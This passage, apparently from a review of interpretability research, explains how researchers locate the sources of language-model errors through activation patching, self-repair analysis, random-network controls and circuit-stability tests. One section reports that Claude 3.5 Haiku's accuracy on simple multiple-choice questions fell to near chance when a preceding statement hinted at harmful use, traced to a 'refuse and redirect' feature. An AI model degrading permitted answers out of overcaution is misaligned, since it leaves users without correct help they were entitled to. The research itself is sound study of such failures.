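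Even where the intervention worked, it wasn't specific to errors. In Llama, it also reversed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants, so the direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong". In another test, the researchers replaced the activation just before a wrong sign with an average from correct runs, but this repaired almost no errors. They had located the step where the model writes the sign, but not what makes the sign wrong.

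### Patching successful runs into failed ones

Natural errors rarely come with a closely matched success for patching, but researchers can construct such pairs for some kinds of failure. Busigin and Pinter (2026) did this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* for a failure that occurs in the first few layers, when a model has to reassemble a word from several tokens.

The way a tokeniser splits a word can make it easy or hard for a model to put the word back together. When Llama 2 7B reads "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it predicts sensible next words such as "technology". But when it reads "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". To measure this effect, Busigin and Pinter split 8,933 words that the model normally reads as one token. Near the end of the network, they compared the activation at the last piece with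 the activation for the whole word. A cosine similarity close to 1 means that the model has put the word back together.

The researchers matched successful and failed splits in two ways. In 6,409 pairs the last piece was the same, as in "po" + "or" (similarity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). In the other 6,254 pairs the first piece was the same, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). They then patched activations from the successful run into the failed one and measured how similar the result was to the successful word. From this they calculated the normalised effect, which is the share of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes.

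| Patched component, at the last piece | Pairs with the same last piece | Pairs with the same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| MLP block with the largest effect | 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

The pattern makes sense because when the first pieces differ, attention has to carry information about them to the last position. When only the last pieces differ, attention carries almost the same information in both runs, and the difference arises when the MLP block combines that information with the last piece. Three attention heads together closed 39% of the gap, although the best one closed only 17% alone and the other two closed 7% as a pair. The researchers count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

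As a control, Busigin and Pinter applied the attention patch to ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The patch also changed what the model predicted next. In failed runs, the model's first choice matched the one for the successful word 3.5% of the time. This rose to 27.6% after the patch, but only to 3.9% in a second control that used an activation from an unrelated word. In successful runs, the figure was 60.4%.

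The two steps appeared in all 12 models tested. The steps took one to five layers in models that encode token positions by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

These results are strong evidence about how models assemble words, but weaker evidence about why they fail. The measure is similarity to the successful word, so patching "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" makes the model represent "poor" but doesn't help it recognise "error". A more direct test of repair would patch between two splits of the same word, for example from "ad" + "vanced" into "advance" + "d". The 53% is an average distance, not the share of failures located. The method can't yet be applied to the rare words and names that tokenisers actually split, because they have no single-token version to compare with.

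### Problems that fail after rewording

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, created matched pairs from 677 school mathematics problems by either replacing people's names or changing the format of numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Neither change affects the answer, but Mistral-7B went from right to wrong on 45.1% of the pairs, Llama-3-8B on 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8%.

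The researchers took 60 of these failures in each model and patched activations from the original problem into the residual stream at the changed tokens, one layer at a time. Patching recovered the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. They conclude that the failures have a clear location in Llama but are spread through the network in the other two.

The zero for Qwen is odd, because a patch after the first layer restores most of the original wording and so should often work, even if the failure has no single location later on. The activations may not have lined up, since "5 dollars" and "$5" can have different numbers of tokens. By contrast, setting the output of one MLP block to zero brought back the right answer for 29 of the 60 failures in Qwen. But the researchers tried every layer for each failure, so some of these recoveries may be luck.

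Lasting repairs were much less successful. Adding an average correction to the activations at selected layers fixed 12.2% of failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Llama did best, as Han and colleagues had expected, but they repaired far fewer of its failures than the 72% they could locate.

### Information that arrives too late

Sometimes a model has the information it needs but computes it in a layer after the one that should use it. In these cases, no single component is at fault. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example, using questions that require two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon as the performer and then Yoko Ono as his spouse. The researchers collected 2,304 failures from six Llama and Pythia models on questions where the model could supply each fact separately.

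"Hopping Too Late" tests the hypothesis that language models fail on questions that combine two facts because they recall the first fact too late, in layers that no longer have access to the second. The test, called back-patching, takes the residual stream from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer of the same run, which gives the model a second chance to use the information. Depending on the model and the position, this corrected 32% to 66% of the failures.

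These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Biran and colleagues also tried to read the intermediate answer (John Lennon) from the activations. It appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. These results only partly support the idea that the intermediate answer comes too late in failures.

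Later work suggests that these errors have more than one cause. *CaKE* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, some failures respond best to back-patching, while others respond better to copying information from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that back-patching may work by strengthening weak recall in the early layers rather than by giving the model more time.

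*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence for a problem of timing. The researchers asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to check simple solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." All four models could do the sums without a mistake, and they could often spot an error like this one, where the two numbers differ. But when the same wrong number appeared in both places ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."), Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only 12% of the prompt pairs correctly, usually because it accepted the wrong solution.

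Using edge attribution patching, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models relied on a few attention heads that compare digits. These "consistency heads", in the lower and middle layers, check whether the two numbers match, not whether the sum is right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of them with outputs from a prompt where the numbers disagreed, the model rejected the wrong solutions far more often. Patching six random heads did not have this effect. The consistency heads therefore control the verdict, but the patch isn't a sensible repair because it makes the model treat two matching numbers as different.

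A probe could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers, after the comparison had taken place. In a second intervention, the researchers therefore added the residual stream from layer 22 to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on the consistent errors improved by around 81% (presumably percentage points), and the model remained almost as good at spotting ordinary mismatches. This supports the view that the model computes the sum and checks it properly, but computes the sum too late for the check to use it.

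### False facts and invented web elements

For false factual answers, the results are less clear. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports experiments that patched single layers in several models. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average effect was about zero at every depth. In StableLM-2 1.6B, patching any layer restored the full effect or more, including on control questions. No layer stood out in either model, so neither result identifies a location. The paper notes that the processing could be spread over many components or have a location that this test missed.

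A false answer is best compared with a correct answer to the same question. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) obtains both by asking a model for the same fact in several formats, only some of which produce the right answer. Researchers can then investigate whether, in the failed attempts, the right answer is missing from the model's computation or present but too weak to become the output.

Agents that use websites sometimes try to click on elements that don't exist. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) identified ten attention heads and three MLP blocks involved in this error. Rescaling their outputs fixed 4.4% of these errors but broke 3.5% of valid actions. A different intervention, on layers 22 to 24, fixed 8.9% and broke 2.4%. If an agent takes more than about four valid actions for each such error, even the better intervention causes more errors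 than it removes.

### Comparison by error type

The shares in the table are not directly comparable, because each group of researchers chose failures differently and used its own definition of a location.

| Error type | Units tested | Share located | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark failures (Tan and colleagues) | Input tokens, residual stream | Most usable failures on three benchmarks, fewer on MATH; 17–41% of failures were usable | Masking input tokens removed all 60 errors tested; no test of internal locations |
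| Wrong signs (Agarwal and colleagues) | Layers, one direction | 70–100% of errors with a clear lead | Subtracting the direction flipped 4–93% of wrong minus signs |
| Split words (Busigin and Pinter) | Attention, MLP blocks, heads | No share of failures; one component closed 53% of the gap on average | Patches from unrelated words and tests on ordinary word pairs |
| Reworded problems (Han and colleagues) | Residual stream at the changed tokens | 72%, 5% and 0% in three models | Repairs at selected layers fixed 12%, 5% and 7% |
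| Two-step recall (Biran and colleagues) | Pairs of layers | 32–66% | No separate test of a fixed pair |
| Missed wrong sums (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | Connections, heads, layers | No share of failures; six heads controlled the verdict | Random heads; moving the right sum to an earlier layer |
| Invented web elements (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*) | Heads, MLP blocks | No share of failures | Rescaling fixed 4–9% and broke 2–4% of valid actions |

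Much of the variation depends on whether researchers could choose a new location for each failure. They could choose a different layer each time to reach the 72% for reworded problems and the 66% for two-step recall. When they applied one intervention, chosen in advance, to every failure, they usually fixed fewer than one in eight. The main exceptions are wrong signs and missed sums. The intervention that corrected the most wrong signs also reversed nearly all the correct minus signs, while the one for missed sums left the model's other judgements largely intact.

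## Compensation, chance and rival localisations

A location can be wrong even when the researcher patched the intended activation and calculated its effect correctly. The network may have compensated for the change, another component may have been enough to cause the same error, the patch may have put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself, or the search may have produced the result by chance.

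### When later components make up for a removed one

Suppose a model prefers "are" to "is" by 2 logits after "The key to the cabinets", and one attention head adds 3 to the logit of "are". If nothing else changed, removing the head would put "is" ahead by 1. But if a later head adds 2 more to "are" than it did before, the logit of "are" falls by only 1. "Are" still leads, and the researcher may conclude that the removed head had little to do with the error.

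A component's direct effect is the change in the output when that component changes and all the others keep their original outputs. Its total effect is the change when later components can respond. In the example, removing the head has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of −1. Researchers call the difference self-repair:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2

Ordinary ablation and activation patching measure a component's total effect. Researchers estimate its direct effect on the next token by converting its output into logits and ignoring its influence on later layers.

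McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced a layer's attention or MLP output at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recorded the logit of the model's first-choice token. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm the layers that rely on it.

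Later layers responded in two ways. When the researchers removed the attention output of layer 18 in one example, the attention output of layer 20 contributed much more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in the response. In the middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training and that some researchers had suspected was the reason models learn to compensate.

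McGrath and colleagues also use a toy model to show that a total effect of zero can have two explanations, which ablation alone cannot distinguish. A backup may have started working only after the removal, in which case the removed component did supply the answer in the original run. Or a later component may have been cancelling the removed component's output all along, in which case that output never influenced the answer.

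In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

They even found self-repair after removing heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later head or MLP block could respond. The cause was the rescaling of the residual stream just before the model calculates its logits. The model divides the stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to a new value, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

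change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, removing the head has a direct effect of −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in the divisor offsets more than half of the direct effect. By a rough estimate, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest. For one head in Pythia-160M, how often the divisor fell depended on the replacement value. It fell on all of these tokens when the researchers inserted zeros, and on 91% when they inserted the head's output on other text.

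Some of the remaining repair came from a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, the last MLP block has 11,008 neurons, and the one that compensated most often made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution. But different neurons did this on different prompts, so researchers can't remove all the backups using a fixed list.

Layers also appear to counteract one another in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues measured what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026). In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network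 and most frequent on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation.

When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer could instead add something in the same direction as what was removed, especially early in the network. They note that this response to removal may be a separate form of self-repair.

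A wrong value in the residual stream after one layer may therefore disappear in the next without affecting the answer. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Much of the research on patching used GPT-2, so those findings may not carry over to newer models.

The best protection against compensation is to measure both the direct and the total effect. If the direct effect is large and the total effect small, the researcher can hold later components at their original outputs, as in path patching, and check whether the answer changes. The researcher can also remove the head and search again for whatever took over. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the divisor fixed and avoiding zeros as replacement values. These steps can reveal a backup, but they don't determine which component to repair. The original head produced the error in the actual run, but correcting that head alone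 may leave the error in place.

### Causes that single tests miss

Ablation and patching rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which a component caused an output if the output would have been different without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses examples from philosophy to show where this idea fails. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so by this test neither rock was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

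The OR circuit has the same structure. Something similar can happen when two neurons both push a third towards the top of its range. Either one alone would bring it almost to the maximum, so removing just one makes little difference.

Philosophers call it preemption when Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have hit a moment later. Self-repair is an example. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to detect than simultaneous causes, because researchers can remove a component they have already found and look for others that begin to matter. With simultaneous causes, researchers have no obvious starting point and may have to search over sets of components.

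It is unclear how often language models have simultaneous causes of this kind. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. He pointed out that several causes of one output usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect. Chen and colleagues later found groups of connections in GPT-2 small where removing one connection had little effect, which suggests that the problem occurs in at least one small model.

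Tracing a chain of causes can also mislead, because the outcome may not depend on the first cause in the chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an early attention head might activate one neuron that adds 2 to the logit of "are" and another that subtracts 2. Someone who traced only the path through the first neuron would attribute the error to the head, although removing the head would leave the logit unchanged.

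A diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output is not enough to show that A affected the output. The inference is safer if all of A's influence has to pass through B, but this is rarely true when B is a single head or neuron.

Keeping only the components that affect the output has the opposite drawback, because it can remove the early steps of a computation. Mueller gives the example of how Pythia-70M, a very small model, continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit included a layer 3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller searched for features that affected this feature rather than the output, and found features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, followed by features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

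In a failing run, the error might originate in a step missing from the circuit. But searching for every local influence also brings in irrelevant features. Mueller's search found a feature for numbers in citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample. To filter out such features, Mueller recommends more varied prompts and a test on separate data. Testing in both directions, by noising and denoising, also finds more causes.

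### Activations that no input would produce

A patched activation comes from a real run, but the network may never produce it together with the activations around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove geometrically that patching separate neurons eventually creates such combinations. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a distance of 1 from zero and include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from zero. The same can happen with almost any set of natural activations, unless they fill a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

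Grant and colleagues also found that three common interventions moved activations away from their natural distribution. These were adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and patching trained directions.

The result can still be valid if the unusual part lies in directions that later weights ignore, because the rest of the network then computes the same thing as before. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, as in the subspace illusion. The patch may then produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. It may also change behaviour in ways that the tested prompts don't reveal. Whether the departure is harmful depends on the claim. An unnatural mechanism matters when a researcher wants to explain an error, but it may not matter when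 the aim is only to control the output.

In a real model, researchers usually can't tell which successful patches worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest version, each pathway is a set of artificial neurons that respond to a direction in the input of an MLP block. Each neuron's threshold is higher than any value the test prompts produce, so the pathway stays inactive and the model's answers don't change. The prompts tested subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". An intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism if it produced the expected answer but stopped doing so once the researchers switched the pathways off.

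Across 1,405,500 interventions, Liu and Chen found that the most obvious warning sign, a patched activation's distance from nearby natural ones, was little use for separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On their scale, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, no score on either task was above 0.62. The pronoun task gave scores of 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading patches were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

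Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeat the patched run but restrict later MLP neurons to the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer. They then calculate

dependence on unusual activity = fall in the logit difference / typical logit difference

Suppose a patch gives a logit difference of 4, the restriction lowers it to 1, and natural runs typically have a difference of 5. The score is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6, which suggests the answer depends heavily on unusual activity.

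This test separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their natural ranges. The scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A version of the test that also compares combinations of neurons raised most of these scores, but the score for pronouns in Qwen remained close to chance.

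Trained interventions were especially likely to use the hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the pronoun in models with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways, except in the version that kept every neuron within its range. This is close to a worst case, because Liu and Chen had designed many of the pathways to favour the expected answer. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training cut the share of successes that relied mainly on them from nearly all to less than 5%.

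In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. The share was about 30% for agreement in unmodified Qwen, but only when the researchers barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures may be too low because the test can miss unusual combinations of neuron values. Still, they suggest the problem is rare for ordinary patches in these models and more serious for trained interventions in places where the real signal is absent.

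### Findings that arise by chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

A search through a network carries the same risk. Suppose patching any one layer has a 5% chance of correcting a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the error. If the layers behave independently, the chance that at least one layer in a 32-layer model does so is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Chance may therefore explain some of the repairs that Han et al. and Biran et al. found by trying many locations for each failure.

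*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stricter control, which is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights. These cannot contain a learned mechanism, so a method that finds one there would be unreliable evidence in a trained network. The comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

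If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper reports that probes on every layer of BERT could distinguish positive from negative film reviews better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Random layers preserve much of the information that the tokens already contain, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the layer computed anything.

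In a test on place names in Pythia-160M, the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude, before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

These results do not show that activation patching produces as many false findings. A random network also has no learned ability to handle agreement that could fail, so researchers need to adapt the control before using it to test where an error is located. They can randomise only one block, as Makelov and colleagues did, or use a partly trained version of the model, or shuffle the labels. Each option tests a different alternative explanation.

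### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even a location that passes a test against chance may not be the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that one circuit could have several valid interpretations. Starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for its location was also ambiguous, because several algorithms passed interchange interventions perfectly, and so did several locations for the same algorithm. The networks were toy models small enough to search exhaustively, so it is unknown how many rivals a typical circuit in a language model has.

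Redundancy is one source of rival explanations. In the OR circuit, A alone, B alone and both together can each reproduce the output when the researcher sets everything else to zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. A further intervention can separate the rivals. If the researcher turns A on when the input is off, the real network's output turns on, but the output of a circuit containing only B would stay off. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the rivals. The paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit instead of choosing one.

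Even a single method may select different circuits from similar data. Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on names, years and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. For each task, they drew 100 datasets at random from the original examples, with some examples repeated and others left out, and found a circuit for each. They compared the circuits by

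overlap = number of connections in both circuits / number of connections in at least one

If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 14 of them, their overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. The actual average overlap was 0.56. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers generated new datasets and to 0.80 when they reworded the prompts. They did not reword the agreement prompts, so these averages are not fully comparable.

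Approximation causes only part of this variation. When Méloux and colleagues patched connections exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect, so a connection can matter much more on one prompt than on another. The gradient-based estimates from plain EAP were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average.

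The settings also made a large difference to which circuit was found. For the task about years in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG, which combined scores across prompts differently and used different replacement activations, produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Someone who tried only one version would not have known that a very different circuit performed about as well.

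In tests on one model and one task, however, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits discovered under different reasonable settings were more alike than random circuits of the same size. The discovered circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for the random ones. A discovered circuit can therefore contain real information about the model even if it does not identify a unique location.

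The effect of one patch in one failing run is exact for the chosen component and replacement value. The uncertainty is in the broader claims researchers base on that effect, such as that the component is the only source of the error or that it causes similar errors on other prompts.

### Checking a claimed location

Several checks can make a localisation more credible, but each rules out a different mistake.

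| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change random components of the same kind and number | Almost any change of this size would alter the answer | Whether some other particular set would work as well |
| Repeat the search on resampled and reworded prompts | The result depends on a few examples or one wording | Mistakes common to every repetition, such as an unsuitable replacement value |
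| Fix the components and settings, then test them on held-out failures | The location was a lucky choice among many | Whether the repair also damages correct answers |
| Use a second method with different assumptions | The result is a by-product of one method | Causes that both methods miss |
| Apply formal tests to a circuit | The circuit fails to reproduce the behaviour or contains unnecessary parts | Whether another circuit would also pass |

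Suppose patching six heads corrects 40% of a model's agreement errors. To test this against chance, a researcher could patch 99 random sets of six heads from the same layers. If two of these sets correct at least 40%, the p-value, calculated as for random networks, is (1 + 2) / (1 + 99), or 0.03. The comparison is fair only if the researcher chose the original heads using different errors from those used in the test, since the best of many sets will look good even if none of them matters. Bertolazzi and colleagues' consistency heads passed a simpler check against random heads, but the truthfulness edits that Wang and Veitch studied often worked just as well at random heads.

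Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable under prompt resampling only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 datasets. Reworded prompts are harder to use for studying errors, because a new wording may lead the model to the right answer and leave no error to locate. The researcher therefore has to report how many reworded prompts still fail and whether the same components matter in those that do.

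A second method adds the most evidence if it could fail for different reasons than the first. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, and both use the same replacement values. Agreement between them can therefore confirm that the estimate was accurate, but not that the replacement values were suitable. Holding later components fixed can reveal compensation, and restricting their activations to natural ranges can reveal some hidden pathways.

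In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three properties a circuit should have: it preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is localised in it, and it contains no unnecessary parts. They tested six circuits from earlier research. Synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, had these properties, while those discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees. The tests assess one proposed circuit at a time, so passing them is evidence for that circuit but doesn't rule out a rival.

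## What a location leaves unexplained

Suppose a location has passed every check. Copying one attention head's output from the run on "The key to the cabinet" into the failing run on "The key to the cabinets" changes the verb from "are" to "is". Patching random heads does not, and the same patch also corrects errors that were not used to find the head. The researcher would still not know what went wrong, because at least three mechanisms could produce this result.

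The head may have received wrong information. Suppose it normally finds the word that earlier layers have marked as the subject and copies that word's number to the end of the prompt. If an earlier component wrongly marked "cabinets", the head worked normally and still delivered "plural". Or the earlier layers may have correctly marked "key", and the head attended to "cabinets" anyway. The head may instead always deliver the number of the latest noun, which is useful for other purposes, and a later MLP block may have used this as the subject's number.

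The patch corrects the verb in all three cases. It overwrites the head's output, so it works whether the error arose in the head or in its input. It also works if the MLP block misreads the signal, because the latest noun in the reference run is singular too.

Two further experiments can distinguish the mechanisms. In one, the researcher sets the subject mark to "key", leaves "cabinets" plural, and lets the head recompute, so that only the suspected part of its input changes. Copying the head's whole input from the reference run would not distinguish them, because a head always gives the same output for the same input and would reproduce its reference output whichever mechanism was responsible.

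The other experiment needs a similar sentence that the model gets right, such as "The key to the boxes". The researcher swaps the head's outputs between the two runs and checks whether the error moves to the other sentence.

| What went wrong | After correcting the subject mark | After swapping the head's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The head received a wrong mark | The error disappears | The error moves to "boxes" |
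| The head attended to the wrong noun | The error remains | The error moves to "boxes" |
| A later block misread a normal output | The error remains | The error stays with "cabinets" |

Real results would be less clear-cut, since several mechanisms can contribute to one error. Changing the subject mark also requires a direction that represents it, and a badly chosen direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. But the distinction matters for repair, which would need to change an earlier component in the first row, the head in the second and a later block in the third.

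*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that mechanistic explanation originally meant an account of how causes produce their effects. A successful patch identifies a cause but doesn't explain how it produces its effect. Barez and colleagues add that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, and conclude that localisation is a useful starting point but "not a self-contained analysis".

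### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary test of similar alternatives in a real model. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions correctly. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The researchers first checked whether the harmful context had changed which answer the model represented as correct. A feature that normally marks correct answers was weaker than before, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one. The information the model needed was therefore usually present.

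The attention heads that select an answer often attended more to the wrong answer than to the right one. The problem therefore arose at these heads or earlier, not in a later component that reversed a correct choice.

A pair of features interfered with these heads. When the heads compare queries with keys, a query feature for "needs a multiple-choice answer" normally matches a key feature for "correct answer". In the harmful context, a key feature for harmful content combined with another query feature and lowered the attention score. The researchers named this query feature "refuse and redirect" because it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The interaction between the two features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

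Subtracting the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93%, and so did subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer heads. The narrower test is more informative because it shows that blocking the feature's effect on these heads' attention is enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

This explanation goes well beyond a location, but parts of it are uncertain. The model's 48.1% accuracy is about what guessing between two options would give, so it was not reliably withholding the right answer, which fits the finding that both options received similar attention. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. If the explanation were complete, weakening the feature on the right answer should also have restored accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm over many layers and features, and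 note that their features do not capture the whole computation.

The origin of the behaviour is also unexplained. The base model, which had not yet gone through the later training that turns it into an assistant, answered every question correctly under the same pressure. Something in that later training must have introduced the error, but the experiments do not show which weights changed or which training examples changed them.

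### Finding the weights behind a signal

A component can be important during a run because it collects signals that weights elsewhere produced. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, developed a method for finding those weights. It needs two models with the same architecture, one of which has a capability that the other lacks or has only weakly. The researchers used base models from the Llama family, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and versions tuned to follow instructions. They copy the tuned weights of one head or neuron into the base model, run it on an unchanged prompt, and calculate

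effect of the weights = (base model with swapped weights − base model) / (tuned model − base model)

Each term measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer aligns with a direction that represents the instruction. The direction is the average difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction in the prompt. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the swap, the effect is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.2.

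Weight patching was compared with a form of activation patching, in which the base model keeps its own weights but receives one component's activation from the tuned model. For an instruction to answer in capital letters, the two methods identified largely different components. Activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching pointed to neurons in the early layers.

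Further tests suggested that the heads and the early neurons have different roles. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced the tuned model's performance, but restoring the same heads in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. The heads appear able to pass on the signal but not to create it. Disabling the early neurons also severely reduced performance, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour. No single neuron accounted for the effect, and performance collapsed once the researchers had disabled enough of them.

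Sun and colleagues then traced which neurons fed into the 20 heads that activation patching had ranked highest. On average, about 34% to 37% of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list, depending on the model. That is far more than chance would produce among hundreds of thousands of neurons. But the tracing score and the estimate the researchers use to screen neurons for weight patching both multiply weight changes by gradients. Both therefore give higher scores to neurons whose weights changed a lot, which may account for some of the overlap.

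The difference in depth may also come partly from the methods. An activation from the tuned model includes the effects of every changed weight before it, which favours later components. Swapped weights, however, act on the base model's activations. Early components receive nearly the same input in both models, but a later component may depend on signals that only the tuned model produces. Its weights could matter a lot in the tuned model and still score close to zero when swapped alone.

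Exact weight patching of every neuron in the largest model would also be slow, taking about 20 days on three graphics processors. The gradient-based estimate takes 28 seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons included only about half of those that exact patching ranked highest.

The method suits errors that appear during fine-tuning. Harm pressure is a natural candidate because the tuned model makes the error and the base model does not. An error already in the base model would need a different pair of models. The results also cover only the weights that changed, and a mechanism may rely on weights that did not change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in earlier training.

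### What "located" can mean

Disagreements about where a network stores a fact or skill arise partly because "located" has several meanings. In the weakest sense, information is located where a researcher can read it out. The evidence is that a probe using only a few neurons, or a single layer, predicts the information correctly on new examples. To claim that the information is mainly there, the researcher also has to show that the same kind of probe does worse on other groups of neurons of the same size, or on other layers. Even then, the model may not use the information.

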